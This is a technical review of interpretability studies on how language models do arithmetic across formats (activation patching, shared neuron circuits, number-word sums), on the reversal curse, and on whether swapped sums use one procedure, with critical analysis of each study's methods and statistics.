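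In the last experiment, the researchers collected up to 600 problems per operation that a model solved in one format (the donor) and failed in another (the target). They then reran the failed question and overwrote the shared neurons at the final position with their activity from the successful run. When the target was symbols, this repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, as noted earlier. For division, activity from word problems repaired about 90%. Activity from code was less reliable, and its success rate fell as the researchers copied more neurons, perhaps because some of the extra activity was specific to code. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures across formats come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one.

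### What a repaired answer can establish

That conclusion depends on what the copied neurons carry, since late neurons can hold the results of earlier steps. If they carry the finished answer, the repair does not show that the failed run had a working procedure.

Llama-3 8B seems to work out which operation a word problem needs before it brings in the numbers. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning), Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) copied the model's whole internal state at the final position, one layer at a time, from a run on one problem (the donor) into a run on another (the target). In one example, the donor problem was 5 + 3 and the target was 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14 the copied state carried only the operation, and the model shifted towards 18, the answer to 11 + 7. From layer 15 the copied state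 began to carry the donor's numbers too, and by layer 18 the model gave the donor's answer, 8.

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar sequence in Llama-3-8B. The researchers let the final position draw on the numbers in a three-number sum only at layers 15 and 16, and the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums it had previously got right. The remaining computation took place at the final position.

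The neurons that Naganna and colleagues copied lie in layers 16 to 31, so many of them act after the answer has formed. Copying them may be like copying the digits from one calculator's display to another's, so that the second shows the right number even if its own adder is broken or missing. This is more likely because a neuron adds the same output vector to the model's state whatever the question's format. Neurons that are enough to produce 95 in one run should therefore push almost any other run towards 95.

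Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head brings "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Copying that neuron's activity into a run on two unrelated words restores "Prize" without the first step, since that run has no "Nobel" for the head to bring forward.

The experiment had two controls. In the first, copying random neurons repaired almost nothing, so copying just any activity from a successful run, or merely disturbing the failed one, is not enough. The repair could still come from copying the answer, since a few dozen random neurons among some 14,000 in a layer would carry little of it. The second control copied the shared neurons from a problem with the same operation but different numbers. If those neurons merely switch addition on, this mismatched copying should repair the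 target as well as matched copying does. If they carry the answer, it should fail or produce the other problem's answer. Failure would therefore rule out a general "start adding" signal, but the matched neurons could still carry the operands, partial results or the finished sum. When Naganna and colleagues discuss the outcome, they compare matched copying only with random neurons, so their argument does not settle even whether the shared neurons merely switch addition on.

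Interventions give better evidence when they cannot copy the answer itself. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues took the donor state from a word problem that used letters instead of numbers and had the answer x − y, and copied it into a run on 5 + 3. At layers 13 to 15, this shifted the model's answer towards 2. The donor contained no numbers, so the target run must have applied the copied operation to its own 5 and 3. The calculation can evidently take its operation from differently worded problems. But this experiment changed right answers into answers to a different problem, rather than repairing failures. To test directly whether failures occur because the procedure is not engaged, an experiment could use a multiplication that the model gets right when it is written as code but wrong when it is written in symbols, and copy only the state from before the numbers appear in the code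 run into the symbol run.

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) also tried to move an operation without its answer. The experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B on operations such as stepping forward or back by one, using sixteen items written as numbers, letters or binary strings. Shan took the model's state for the number before 3, subtracted its state for the number after 3, and added the difference to its state for the letter after i. If the difference encodes the change of operation, the answer should move from j towards h.

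Shan made these changes in layers 20 and 21, just before copied states began to carry the answer. Of 36 combinations of wording, notation and operation, one passed in both rounds of testing. However, the model was accurate enough to test on only 12 combinations in the first round and six in the second, so the result is weaker evidence against transfer than one pass in 36 suggests. For the combination that passed, the added difference closed about 55% of the gap in the model's preference between the two answers. A difference taken from the wrong operation closed about 29%, so roughly half of the effect was not specific to the operation.

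The clearest repair of this kind comes from models that read images. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three such models on five tasks, including counting and two-number arithmetic, with each task given both as text and as images. The internal states for an image resembled those for the equivalent text only in later layers, after the model had already used the image's earlier states to process the rest of the prompt. Copying the late states back into earlier layers of a new run on the same image raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text.

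No answer came from a successful run here, so the improvement must come from mechanisms the model already had. Doing the same with text usually helped less, which suggests that extra processing alone does not explain the benefit. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the best-performing pair of layers for each case, and two thirds of the gap remained.

### Sums in number words

A different kind of evidence comes from measuring whether a model uses the same neurons when it succeeds and when it fails. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits, and appeared in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four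 plus twenty-two equals".

To find the neurons behind an answer, the researchers compared each problem x with a version x′ in which every plus became a minus and every minus a plus. They then gave each neuron i the score

scoreᵢ = [aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x′)] · ∂M/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activity at the final position and M measures how strongly the model favours its own answer to x over its own answer to x′. The score estimates what patching the neuron would do. Using the model's own answers is important in formats where it is usually wrong, because the correct answers would point to neurons that could have produced them, not to those that the model used.

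The circuit for each format was the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. The table shows median accuracy, the average overlap with the circuit for digits (neurons in both circuits divided by neurons in either), and how closely this overlap tracked accuracy across the 13 models.

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with circuit for digits | Correlation of overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
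| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

An overlap of 0.145 between circuits of equal size means that the English circuit shares about 25% of its neurons with the circuit for digits. The Spanish circuit shares 14% and the Italian 13%. These overlaps are small, but random selections of neurons would share only 1%.

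The correlations fit the idea that a model answers verbal sums correctly to the extent that it uses its procedure for digits. They are imprecise because they are based on only 13 models, and the one for Italian could be due to chance. Accuracy and neuron similarity could also have a common cause. For instance, a model trained on more Spanish might be more accurate in Spanish and use more similar neurons, without the similarity causing the accuracy.

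Comparisons within a single model avoid this problem. For each verbal problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the neurons in the circuit for digits, a total they call the problem's loading. Correctly solved problems had significantly higher loadings in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation between loading and correctness was about 0.3 to 0.4. Actually patching the neurons, instead of estimating the effect of doing so, gave a positive correlation in 35 of 38 combinations of model and language.

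When a problem barely engaged the circuit for digits, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but not certain, as one would expect if the procedure is necessary but not sufficient. A model might engage the right neurons and still misread "seventy" as "seventeen", or make a mistake that it also makes with digits.

Part of the asymmetry follows from low accuracy, though. A typical model gets about 93% of the Italian answers wrong, so predicting that it will always fail is right that often without any information about its neurons. The English results are more informative, because models get over a third of those problems right and still fail on nearly all that have a low loading.

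A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted success at least as well as loading. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, and loading explained 11.0%. In Spanish the figures were 20.4% and 5.3%. Loading still added information after controlling for uncertainty, so it does more than measure confidence, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

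### A common core or a small overlap

Naganna and colleagues emphasise a core of neurons common to all formats, while de Varda and colleagues report small overlaps that vary with accuracy. Their numbers differ less than these descriptions suggest. In both studies, the formats closest to digits shared about a quarter of the listed neurons. Naganna and colleagues then showed that these shared neurons contribute much of the computation, while de Varda and colleagues examined what happens as the overlap shrinks.

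The selection of problems probably explains part of the remaining difference. Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons only on problems that the model solved, so their lists reflect what successful cases have in common across formats. De Varda and colleagues also included failures, which made up nearly all of the Italian cases. If failures occur because a question does not engage the usual neurons, lists made mostly from failures should overlap less with the circuit for digits, even if the successful cases use the same procedure.

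Another experiment by de Varda and colleagues supports this explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, they made one circuit from 1,600 problems written in digits that the model had solved and another from 400 that it had failed. Loading on the first circuit correlated with success on verbal problems at 0.30 to 0.38. Loading on the second barely correlated with it (−0.05 to 0.11), although the smaller sample may also have made that circuit noisier.

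They also built a circuit for each format from samples with the same 80% accuracy. Every format's circuit then predicted success in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53, as one would expect if all formats share some machinery. They don't report how much the balanced circuits overlap, which would show how much of the original difference came from failures.

The choice of neurons also affects the result. Swapping plus and minus leaves the numbers unchanged, so a neuron that responds only to a number, such as one for an even first operand, has the same activity in both runs and scores zero. The method therefore misses such neurons, though it can find those that depend on the operation or the result. Naganna and colleagues' lists include many neurons that respond to operands. Their numbers were also single tokens in every format, whereas number words often span several tokens,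 and a model that answers in words has to begin with something like "sixty" instead of "66". Some of the low overlap may therefore come from reading and writing number words rather than from the calculation itself.

### How circuits depend on the prompts used to find them

An overlap of 0.145 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two circuits for the same task would be. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five models on six tasks, including addition. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Two standard methods for ranking neurons, applied to the same task, produced circuits with an overlap of 0.16. De Varda and colleagues used one method and averaged over many problems, so the figures are not directly comparable, but an overlap this low does not prove that the procedures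 are separate.

A large overlap between circuits does not prove a shared procedure either. When Li and Subramani built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, the overlap between different tasks averaged 0.56 with one method. With that method, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. These large components are needed for nearly every task. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, so the neuron-level comparisons across formats are more meaningful.

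Different components can also perform the same function. In the study of image-reading models, the components that processed the question in the text and image versions had a normalised overlap of only 12%, yet Nikankin and colleagues could swap one set for the other with little loss of performance. Swapping the components that processed the picture or the text itself destroyed performance, so the functional difference lay in how the models took in the data.

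Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed that the choice of prompts can also make two mechanisms look like one. They mixed addition prompts with prompts for an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model without the circuit. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit can therefore account for a mixed set of prompts by containing separate parts for different prompts.

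The same team varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks and checked whether the circuit for one version also worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. Addition was more uniform than most tasks. Of its five pairs, three transferred both ways and two transferred one way. In one of the one-way cases, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for adding three.

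Naganna and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by finding a circuit for each format separately before looking for neurons the circuits share. But they average over many different sums within each format, so the shared set could still contain one group of neurons for some sums and another group for the rest.

### Why shared heuristics are not yet one algorithm

Many of the shared neurons appear to keep much of their role when the format changes. Naganna and colleagues sorted them into the same families of heuristics as *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, such as neurons that respond to a range of results or to a particular remainder. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 54% of the labelled neurons belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operations the figure was 20–25%, also far above chance.

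Both views about inconsistent answers can be true of the same model. Suppose one neuron promotes answers from 90 to 100 and another promotes answers that end in 5. If both fire on 37 + 58 written in symbols and as a word problem, the two questions share a procedure, but that procedure is still a collection of narrow rules. A word problem might also fail to activate one of the neurons strongly enough, in which case the model has the separate heuristics but does not fully use them.

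Shared neurons alone would not show that a model has an algorithm for addition, which is a sequence of steps that works for any numbers, as column addition does. De Varda and colleagues say that their method measures whether two formats engage the same units, not what those units compute. Testing numbers beyond the range that the heuristics cover should help distinguish an algorithm from shared heuristics. A model that has a general algorithm and uses it properly could add such numbers in any format, while a shared set of range and remainder detectors would fail in all formats. Neither study includes such numbers. The answers in one stop at 999, and the operands in the other have at most three digits.

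## The view that reversal failures come from the direction of training

Many researchers attribute the reversal curse to the direction of training. A language model trained on "A is B" has practised getting from A to B, but not from B to A. Similarly, a student who learns French from cards that always show the French word first may translate "cheval" at once but hesitate over the French for "horse". If this explanation is right, a model's failure on the reverse question reflects what it practised, and the model may still have the general rule that connects the two statements.

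Berglund and colleagues started this debate with experiments on invented celebrities, real families and reversed instructions.

### Invented celebrities

Facts that no model has seen make the cleanest test, so Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random. One invented person was Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means they trained the finished model further. The name always came before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The table shows how often the largest version of GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer to newly worded questions.

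| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, since an exact match is harder to achieve for a whole description than for a name.

A model that fails to produce the right name might still give it a higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues checked this in 12 training runs across four model sizes, and found no significant difference in probability between the right name and a random one. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was slightly less probable on average. A small version of GPT-3 still scored zero on the reverse questions when trained on more data, with 100 facts per order and 100 wordings of each.

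Part of this failure may come from a learned preference for names that followed a description in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same data and compared the probability it gave the right name with the probabilities it gave three wrong names. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, but the model's accuracy was close to zero, and it always preferred names that had followed a description. A score below chance means something pushed the model away from the right name, so the score doesn't measure how much the model had learned about the reverse. A fairer test would offer only names that had come first in training.

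### Real families

GPT-4's scores of 79% for naming a parent and 33% for naming a child come from the second experiment, on 1,000 popular celebrities. The 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so its forward accuracy on those pairs is 100% by construction. This selection makes the gap look larger. The experiment also did not include a search for pairs that GPT-4 could answer from the parent but not from the child.

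A more serious weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 trained on. Far more is written about famous children than about their parents, and that writing probably tends to name the child first. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name may be a poor cue for Tom Cruise's because sentences rarely put it first, or simply because it is rare. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative. They also considered whether GPT-4 had learned to withhold personal information, but that explanation is less likely because Llama-1 models without any such training showed the same asymmetry.

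### Reversed instructions

In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. One set of instructions put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). When the models were then asked the questions, those trained on question-first instructions answered correctly more than 80% of the time, and those trained on answer-first instructions less than 7% of the time. The pattern therefore extends beyond names and descriptions to instructions.

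### What training on a sentence changes

In terms of probabilities, training on "A is B" raises

log P(A) + log P(is | A) + log P(B | A is)

The last term trains the model to answer the forward question. The first term makes A more probable at the start of a text, before B has appeared. No term trains the model to predict A after B.

Probability theory does connect the two directions. By Bayes' rule,

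P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

If a system's probabilities all came from one consistent distribution, a system that had learned "A is B" would get the reverse question right without further training. A transformer computes each probability separately from its weights, and training on one sentence does not force its probabilities for other sentences to be consistent with it. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. They also cite Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples affect the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in which A came before B did far more to make a model produce B after A than examples in the opposite order.

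If the forward direction holds the knowledge, it should be possible to recover reverse answers from it. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, recovered them from four open models that rarely named a true child when completing "[parent]'s child is". For each candidate child, they measured how probable the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is", then chose the candidate that made it most probable.

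Seo and Lim tested the method on 512 parents, each with a list of 64 names that included a true child. Scoring the names in the child-to-parent direction picked a true child for 87.9% of the parents when the wrong names were random, and for 71.3% when they resembled the right one. Scoring them in the direction of the question, with a correction for names that are probable anyway, did so for 73.4% and 55.9%. The models were better at recognising the answer in the familiar direction. But even the lower scores are far above the roughly 2% expected from guessing, so these models had some usable information in the reverse direction, though shared surnames may have helped.

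Seo and Lim used the same method to address the problem of fame in the celebrity experiment. They collected 1,024 further facts in which the parent was well known and the child had no English Wikipedia article. For these families, scoring from parent to child worked better. The easier direction therefore depended on which person was notable, not on whether the sentence said "parent" or "child". Seo and Lim suggest that text about a notable person more often begins with that person, which fits the training-direction explanation. But the two groups of families also differed in era and in their names, so fame may not fully explain why the easier direction changed.

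### The missing weights in a one-layer network

Ma and colleagues proved a version of the explanation for a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has one attention layer. Its input is a person and a relation, such as Alice and "husband", and it scores every possible answer. Each person a in one group has exactly one partner b in another. Attention is fixed so that both inputs count equally, which gives

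scores = ½Wz(person) + ½Wz(relation)

Here z is the vector that represents an input, and W is the product of two matrices that the network learns. Each person has a separate position in the vectors, so each entry of W is a weight from one person as input to one person as answer. For a single couple, the relevant weights are:

| | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer a** | f | g |
| **Answer b** | l | m |

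Forward questions use l, and reverse questions need g.

Many different sets of weights can answer the forward questions, so the result depends on which set training favours. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small changes that reduce the error. For this network, earlier mathematical work shows that it tends towards weights that separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin while keeping the sum of the matrix's singular values as small as possible. Singular values measure the strengths of the independent patterns that make up a matrix. For the small table above, their sum is

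√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

If the forward question requires l = 1, then with f and m at zero the sum is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. The full proof shows that, for two or more couples, all the weights from b to a are likewise zero. Given b and the reverse relation, the network therefore scores every person in the first group equally, so it can only guess among the possible partners even though it has learned the forward facts perfectly.

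The remedy, which Ma and colleagues call an identity bridge, adds questions whose answer is the person in the question. These questions require f = 1 and m = 1. The sum is now

√(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|)

It is about 2.24 when g = 0 and exactly 2 when g = 1. Training therefore favours a positive weight for the reverse question even though no reverse question appears in the data. When all four weights are equal, one pattern covers the whole couple, which gives a lower value than using several patterns.

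When all four weights are equal, input b raises the scores of a and b by the same amount, so the relation has to determine which scores higher. The network can separate them because Ma and colleagues set the vector for the reverse relation to the exact opposite of the forward relation's vector. They regard this as an idealised version of what a pretrained model has already learned about words such as "husband" and "wife". The proof thus shows how a network that already represents two relations as opposites can fill in a missing link, but not how it would learn that they are opposites.

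### Identity sentences in a language model

The simplest form of the remedy failed in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. When they added plain identity sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to answer reverse questions. The 50% success rate came from a reworded version with three kinds of question:

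- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (repeated six times)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The second question adds no new fact, but it makes Alice the answer to a question about a wife. This agrees with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, which found in experiments with other training methods that reversal requires training the model to predict A. The remedy may therefore work by giving the model some of the missing practice at predicting Alice, without mentioning the couple in reverse.

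Training on sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" can also teach a model a shortcut, which is to repeat the name that follows "the wife of", and so answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The model learned this shortcut within a few steps of training, long before it learned any reversals, and the two then competed. Success also fell as names got longer, from close to 100% for "names" that were single-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and about 10% for three-token names. This drop is hard to explain by training direction alone, since the order of the sentences was the same in each case.

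Seo and Lim trained an eight-billion-parameter model with identity-bridge data on real parents and children. The model correctly gave a child's full name only 1.3% of the time, no better than a similar model trained without such data. Real full names are often long, so this result fits the drop that Ma and colleagues found, although other differences in training may also have mattered.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, instead attribute the reversal curse to how transformers represent concepts. Ma and colleagues summarise their view as saying that a model's representations of the same concept are inconsistent and its representations of different concepts are entangled. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts internal representations instead of words. It answered reverse questions without specially reversed data or attention to later words, so one-way training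 text does not make the reversal curse inevitable. Entanglement still limited the model, and the paper reports that it grew with the number of layers.

### Facts in the prompt

Models can reverse facts stated in the prompt, which is evidence that they have the rule of reversal. Berglund and colleagues obtained near-perfect results this way, but their test was easy. Each prompt stated the one fact the model needed and included three worked examples, so the model could succeed by copying a phrase from a nearby line. Lampinen and colleagues made the test harder by placing the entire celebrity dataset in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to find the right fact among all the others, and it still reversed the facts with almost perfect accuracy.

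The order in which a fact is stated matters less in the prompt because both halves are already there when the model processes the question. Attention can find the description that the question repeats and retrieve the name beside it, whichever came first. When the fact is only in the weights, the model has no sentence to attend to. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can make the inference when the fact is in the prompt, but not that its weights contain a link from B to A.

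The prompt's advantage was smaller in another dataset, which had 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Nonsense words may make it harder for a model to reason over a long prompt. In preliminary tests, replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also reduced the model's accuracy.

Lampinen and colleagues also found an exception to the failure of fine-tuning. They built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The categories formed a hierarchy. For example, birds include eagles, and eagles have wings. After fine-tuning on about 2,200 short documents, the model reversed some relations more often than chance, although it still did better when the documents were in the prompt. Related facts may have helped, since learning that eagles have wings could lead a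 model to connect eagles with birds, even if no sentence puts eagles first and birds second. This could be association instead of logic, but it means that a model can sometimes reverse a relation that its training documents state in only one direction.

### Recognising an answer

Multiple-choice questions appear to show that models have learned more than they state when answering open questions. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open models on the two one-way sets of celebrity facts, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range across the six models. The open-question scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the response.

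| Order in training | Question | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Gives the name (trained order) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name, then description | Gives the description (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description, then name | Gives the description (trained order) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description, then name | Gives the name (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

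For facts that put the name first, models given answer options were as accurate on reversed questions as on unreversed ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models can understand that the name and the description belong to the same person, but have difficulty recalling the name from the description.

Showing the options also lets a model use the forward direction. Given a description and four names, it can recall a description for each name and choose the one that matches. This explains why models in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues scored near zero on the same kind of celebrity facts. Their test also compared one right name with three wrong ones, but it did not show the options to the model. It measured only the probability of each name after the description, the direction that training had neglected. The models and the training differed too, but the contrast suggests that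 seeing the names accounts for the gap in scores.

For description-first facts, even models that could state the right name without help did little better than guess when they had to choose it from a list. Lin and colleagues propose that models begin with names whenever a question contains them. When asked to write down a relevant fact before answering, the models wrote one with a name as its subject in 70–100% of cases. Starting from the name reverses the order in which description-first facts were learned. A simple two-way association between name and description cannot explain the poor multiple-choice results, because the two appeared together equally often in both sets of facts.

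More recent models show a similar pattern. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for the item that came later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asked for the earlier one. Without written reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. For instance, among the facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it could answer the direct question for 82.9% and the reverse question for 74%. When the questions were multiple-choice, nine models did better on the reverse questions and four did about equally well on both.

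Calderon and colleagues interpret this as a failure of recall rather than a missing two-way association. But their multiple-choice questions put the answer in the prompt, so a model could use the forward direction to check each option. The results therefore fit either a one-way association or a two-way association that is hard to use. The nine-point gap in GPT-5 is also an uncertain measure of the effect of training direction, since many of these facts probably appear in the opposite order elsewhere in its training text.

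### Why examples in both orders did not help

If a model has the rule and only lacks practice with a particular fact, training it on other facts in both orders might lead it to apply the rule. Berglund and colleagues tried this in their celebrity experiment, where half of the documents described a separate group of 30 people, with each fact in both orders. The models still failed to reverse the one-way facts. Their experiment with instructions included even more examples. Of the 1,100 answer-first instructions, 1,000 came with an ordinary question and answer that showed what the instruction meant, yet accuracy on the remaining 100 stayed below 7%.

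The best reply to the claim that the models only lacked practice is that they could have learned to reverse facts from ordinary text. People often state the same fact both ways, so when "A is B" appears in one place, "B is A" is more likely to appear elsewhere. A model that had learned this pattern and was then trained on "A is B" would make A at least slightly more probable after B. Berglund and colleagues found no such increase. They call this a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the models did not learn from the wider pattern how to treat a new fact.

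Defenders of the training-direction view reply that when a fact appears in both orders, a model can learn to predict each sentence separately, and that it gains nothing in training from applying the pattern to another fact whose reverse never appears. Lin and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained models on extra celebrities together with multiple-choice questions about them. The models improved on questions about those celebrities but not on questions about the others, even when the training included written steps for recalling the relevant fact.

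Reversing every sentence would also lead a model into errors, since an eagle is a bird but a bird need not be an eagle. Jeon and colleagues warn that a test that simply exchanges A and B may reward such errors. A useful rule would have to apply only when a description picks out one person, or replace a relation with its converse. Thirty celebrities may be too few to teach this rule, although pretraining should already have provided many more examples.

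The experiments therefore count against the idea that a model automatically applies the rule to everything it learns. They leave open a weaker claim, which the results with prompts support, that a model can reverse a fact stated in its prompt but does not learn the reverse through ordinary training on the fact.

### From stored facts to addition

The training-direction explanation does not predict a failure on swapped sums. The answer comes last in both 37 + 58 = 95 and 58 + 37 = 95, so both train the model to predict a sum from its operands. A model that stored small sums as separate strings might still be more accurate on one order because it had seen that order more often. But memorization could not explain different answers to the two orders of random twenty-digit sums, because there are too many such sums to store.

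An inverse pair, such as multiplication and division, is more like a reversed fact. Training on 7 × 8 = 56 gives a model practice in predicting 56, but not in recovering 7 from 56 and 8. The comparison applies only if the model retrieves the answer from memory, because a model with a procedure for division could calculate 56 ÷ 8 without having seen that multiplication.

Lampinen and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to compare facts with procedures. They taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming expressions, roughly like taking a derivative in calculus, and tested it on combinations of rules it had not seen. As with facts, the model generally did better with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. But the test used new combinations rather than reversals, and different factors seemed to drive the results, so the similarity is too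 loose to show that facts and procedures fail for the same reason.

Stored facts can limit a model's arithmetic when it has to recall the numbers from memory. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* reports that models that had learned to reverse facts could also combine stored information as they learned it, which let them solve large arithmetic problems. An ordinary addition problem includes the numbers to be added, so failures to reverse stored facts are very weak evidence about how a model adds.

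## Whether a + b and b + a are computed the same way

A model that answers 58 + 37 correctly and 37 + 58 wrongly may compute the two sums differently, or it may simply make mistakes. A student who gets 80% of sums right will sometimes get a sum right once and wrong once, even when it is written the same way both times. Mismatched answers are therefore evidence about order only if their number differs from what ordinary mistakes would produce.

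### How many violations to expect by chance

Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its success in one order is independent of its success in the other. The probability that it gets a + b right and b + a wrong is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the probability that it gets exactly one right is 2p(1 − p).

In their table's caption, Yan and colleagues describe their count as the number of pairs in which the model gets A + B right and B + A wrong, but their text adds "or vice versa". The table below compares both versions with the counts at temperature 0 for violations in at least five of ten samples, out of 50,000 pairs.

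| Model | Accuracy | Violations counted | Expected if only one order counts | Expected if either order counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32.95% | 11,918 | 11,046 | 22,093 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 43.34% | 13,324 | 12,278 | 24,556 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.00% | 7,442 | 7,055 | 14,110 |

If the caption is right, all three models have 5–9% more violations than chance would produce. If the text is right, they have only a little over half as many as chance would, which means the models tend to get both orders right or both wrong.

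The text is more likely to be right. The value of p(1 − p) is at most 25%, when p = 0.5, but the count for Llama3.1-8B is 26.6% of the pairs. If that count covered only one order, getting a sum right in one order would have to make the model more likely to get it wrong in the other, which would be strange for two questions with the same digits. This argument is not conclusive, because the threshold could inflate the count if a question answered correctly in exactly five of ten samples qualifies as both a success and a failure. The accuracy figures also probably come from runs at temperature 0.7, so the expected numbers are approximate.

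### Mixing easy and hard sums

A more serious flaw is that the baseline treats every sum as equally difficult. If half the sums in a test are easy, with an accuracy of 0.9 in either order, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.1, then the probability of getting a + b right and b + a wrong is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% in both groups. The baseline uses the overall accuracy of 0.5 and predicts 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A researcher who relied on it would find far fewer violations than expected and might conclude that the two orders share a procedure, even though only the difficulty of the sum connects them.

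In general, if sum i has accuracy pᵢ in both orders, the expected rate for one given order is

average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p(1 − p) − variance of pᵢ

where p is the overall accuracy. In the example, the variance is 0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

Yan and colleagues report Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy for 17 lengths between 3 and 20 digits, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If each length has equal weight, the average accuracy is 77.9%, which suggests a rate of 17.2% for one given order. Calculating the rate separately for each length and then averaging gives 15.6%, so differences in length lower the baseline by only about a tenth.

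But sums of the same length also differ in difficulty, since some need many carries and others none. If violations in either order count, a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points in the difficulty of individual sums would explain all 7,442 of Qwen's violations. Length alone accounts for about 13 points. Without the accuracy for each sum, the total cannot show whether order matters.

A better test would compare swapping a sum with simply repeating it. Let p be the model's accuracy on a + b and p′ its accuracy on b + a. Two attempts in different orders disagree about correctness with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). Two attempts in the same order disagree, averaged over the two orders, with probability p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′). The difference is

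(p − p′)²

The difference between the disagreement rates for swapped and repeated attempts is zero when order does not affect accuracy, however hard the sum is. If accuracy is 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, swapped attempts disagree 50% of the time and repeated attempts 34%, a difference of 0.4², or 16 percentage points. The study's ten samples of each question at temperature 0.7 are enough for a rough estimate. A positive difference would show that order affects accuracy, but a difference of zero would not show that the model has one procedure, because two procedures can be equally accurate.

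### When both answers are wrong

Violation counts leave out pairs where the model gives the same wrong answer in both orders, but these pairs can be more informative than pairs it gets right. All correct procedures give 95 for 37 + 58, so two correct answers could easily come from separate mechanisms. Wrong answers can vary much more, so if a model answers 41,306 to both orders of a sum whose answer is 52,917, the two answers probably have a common cause.

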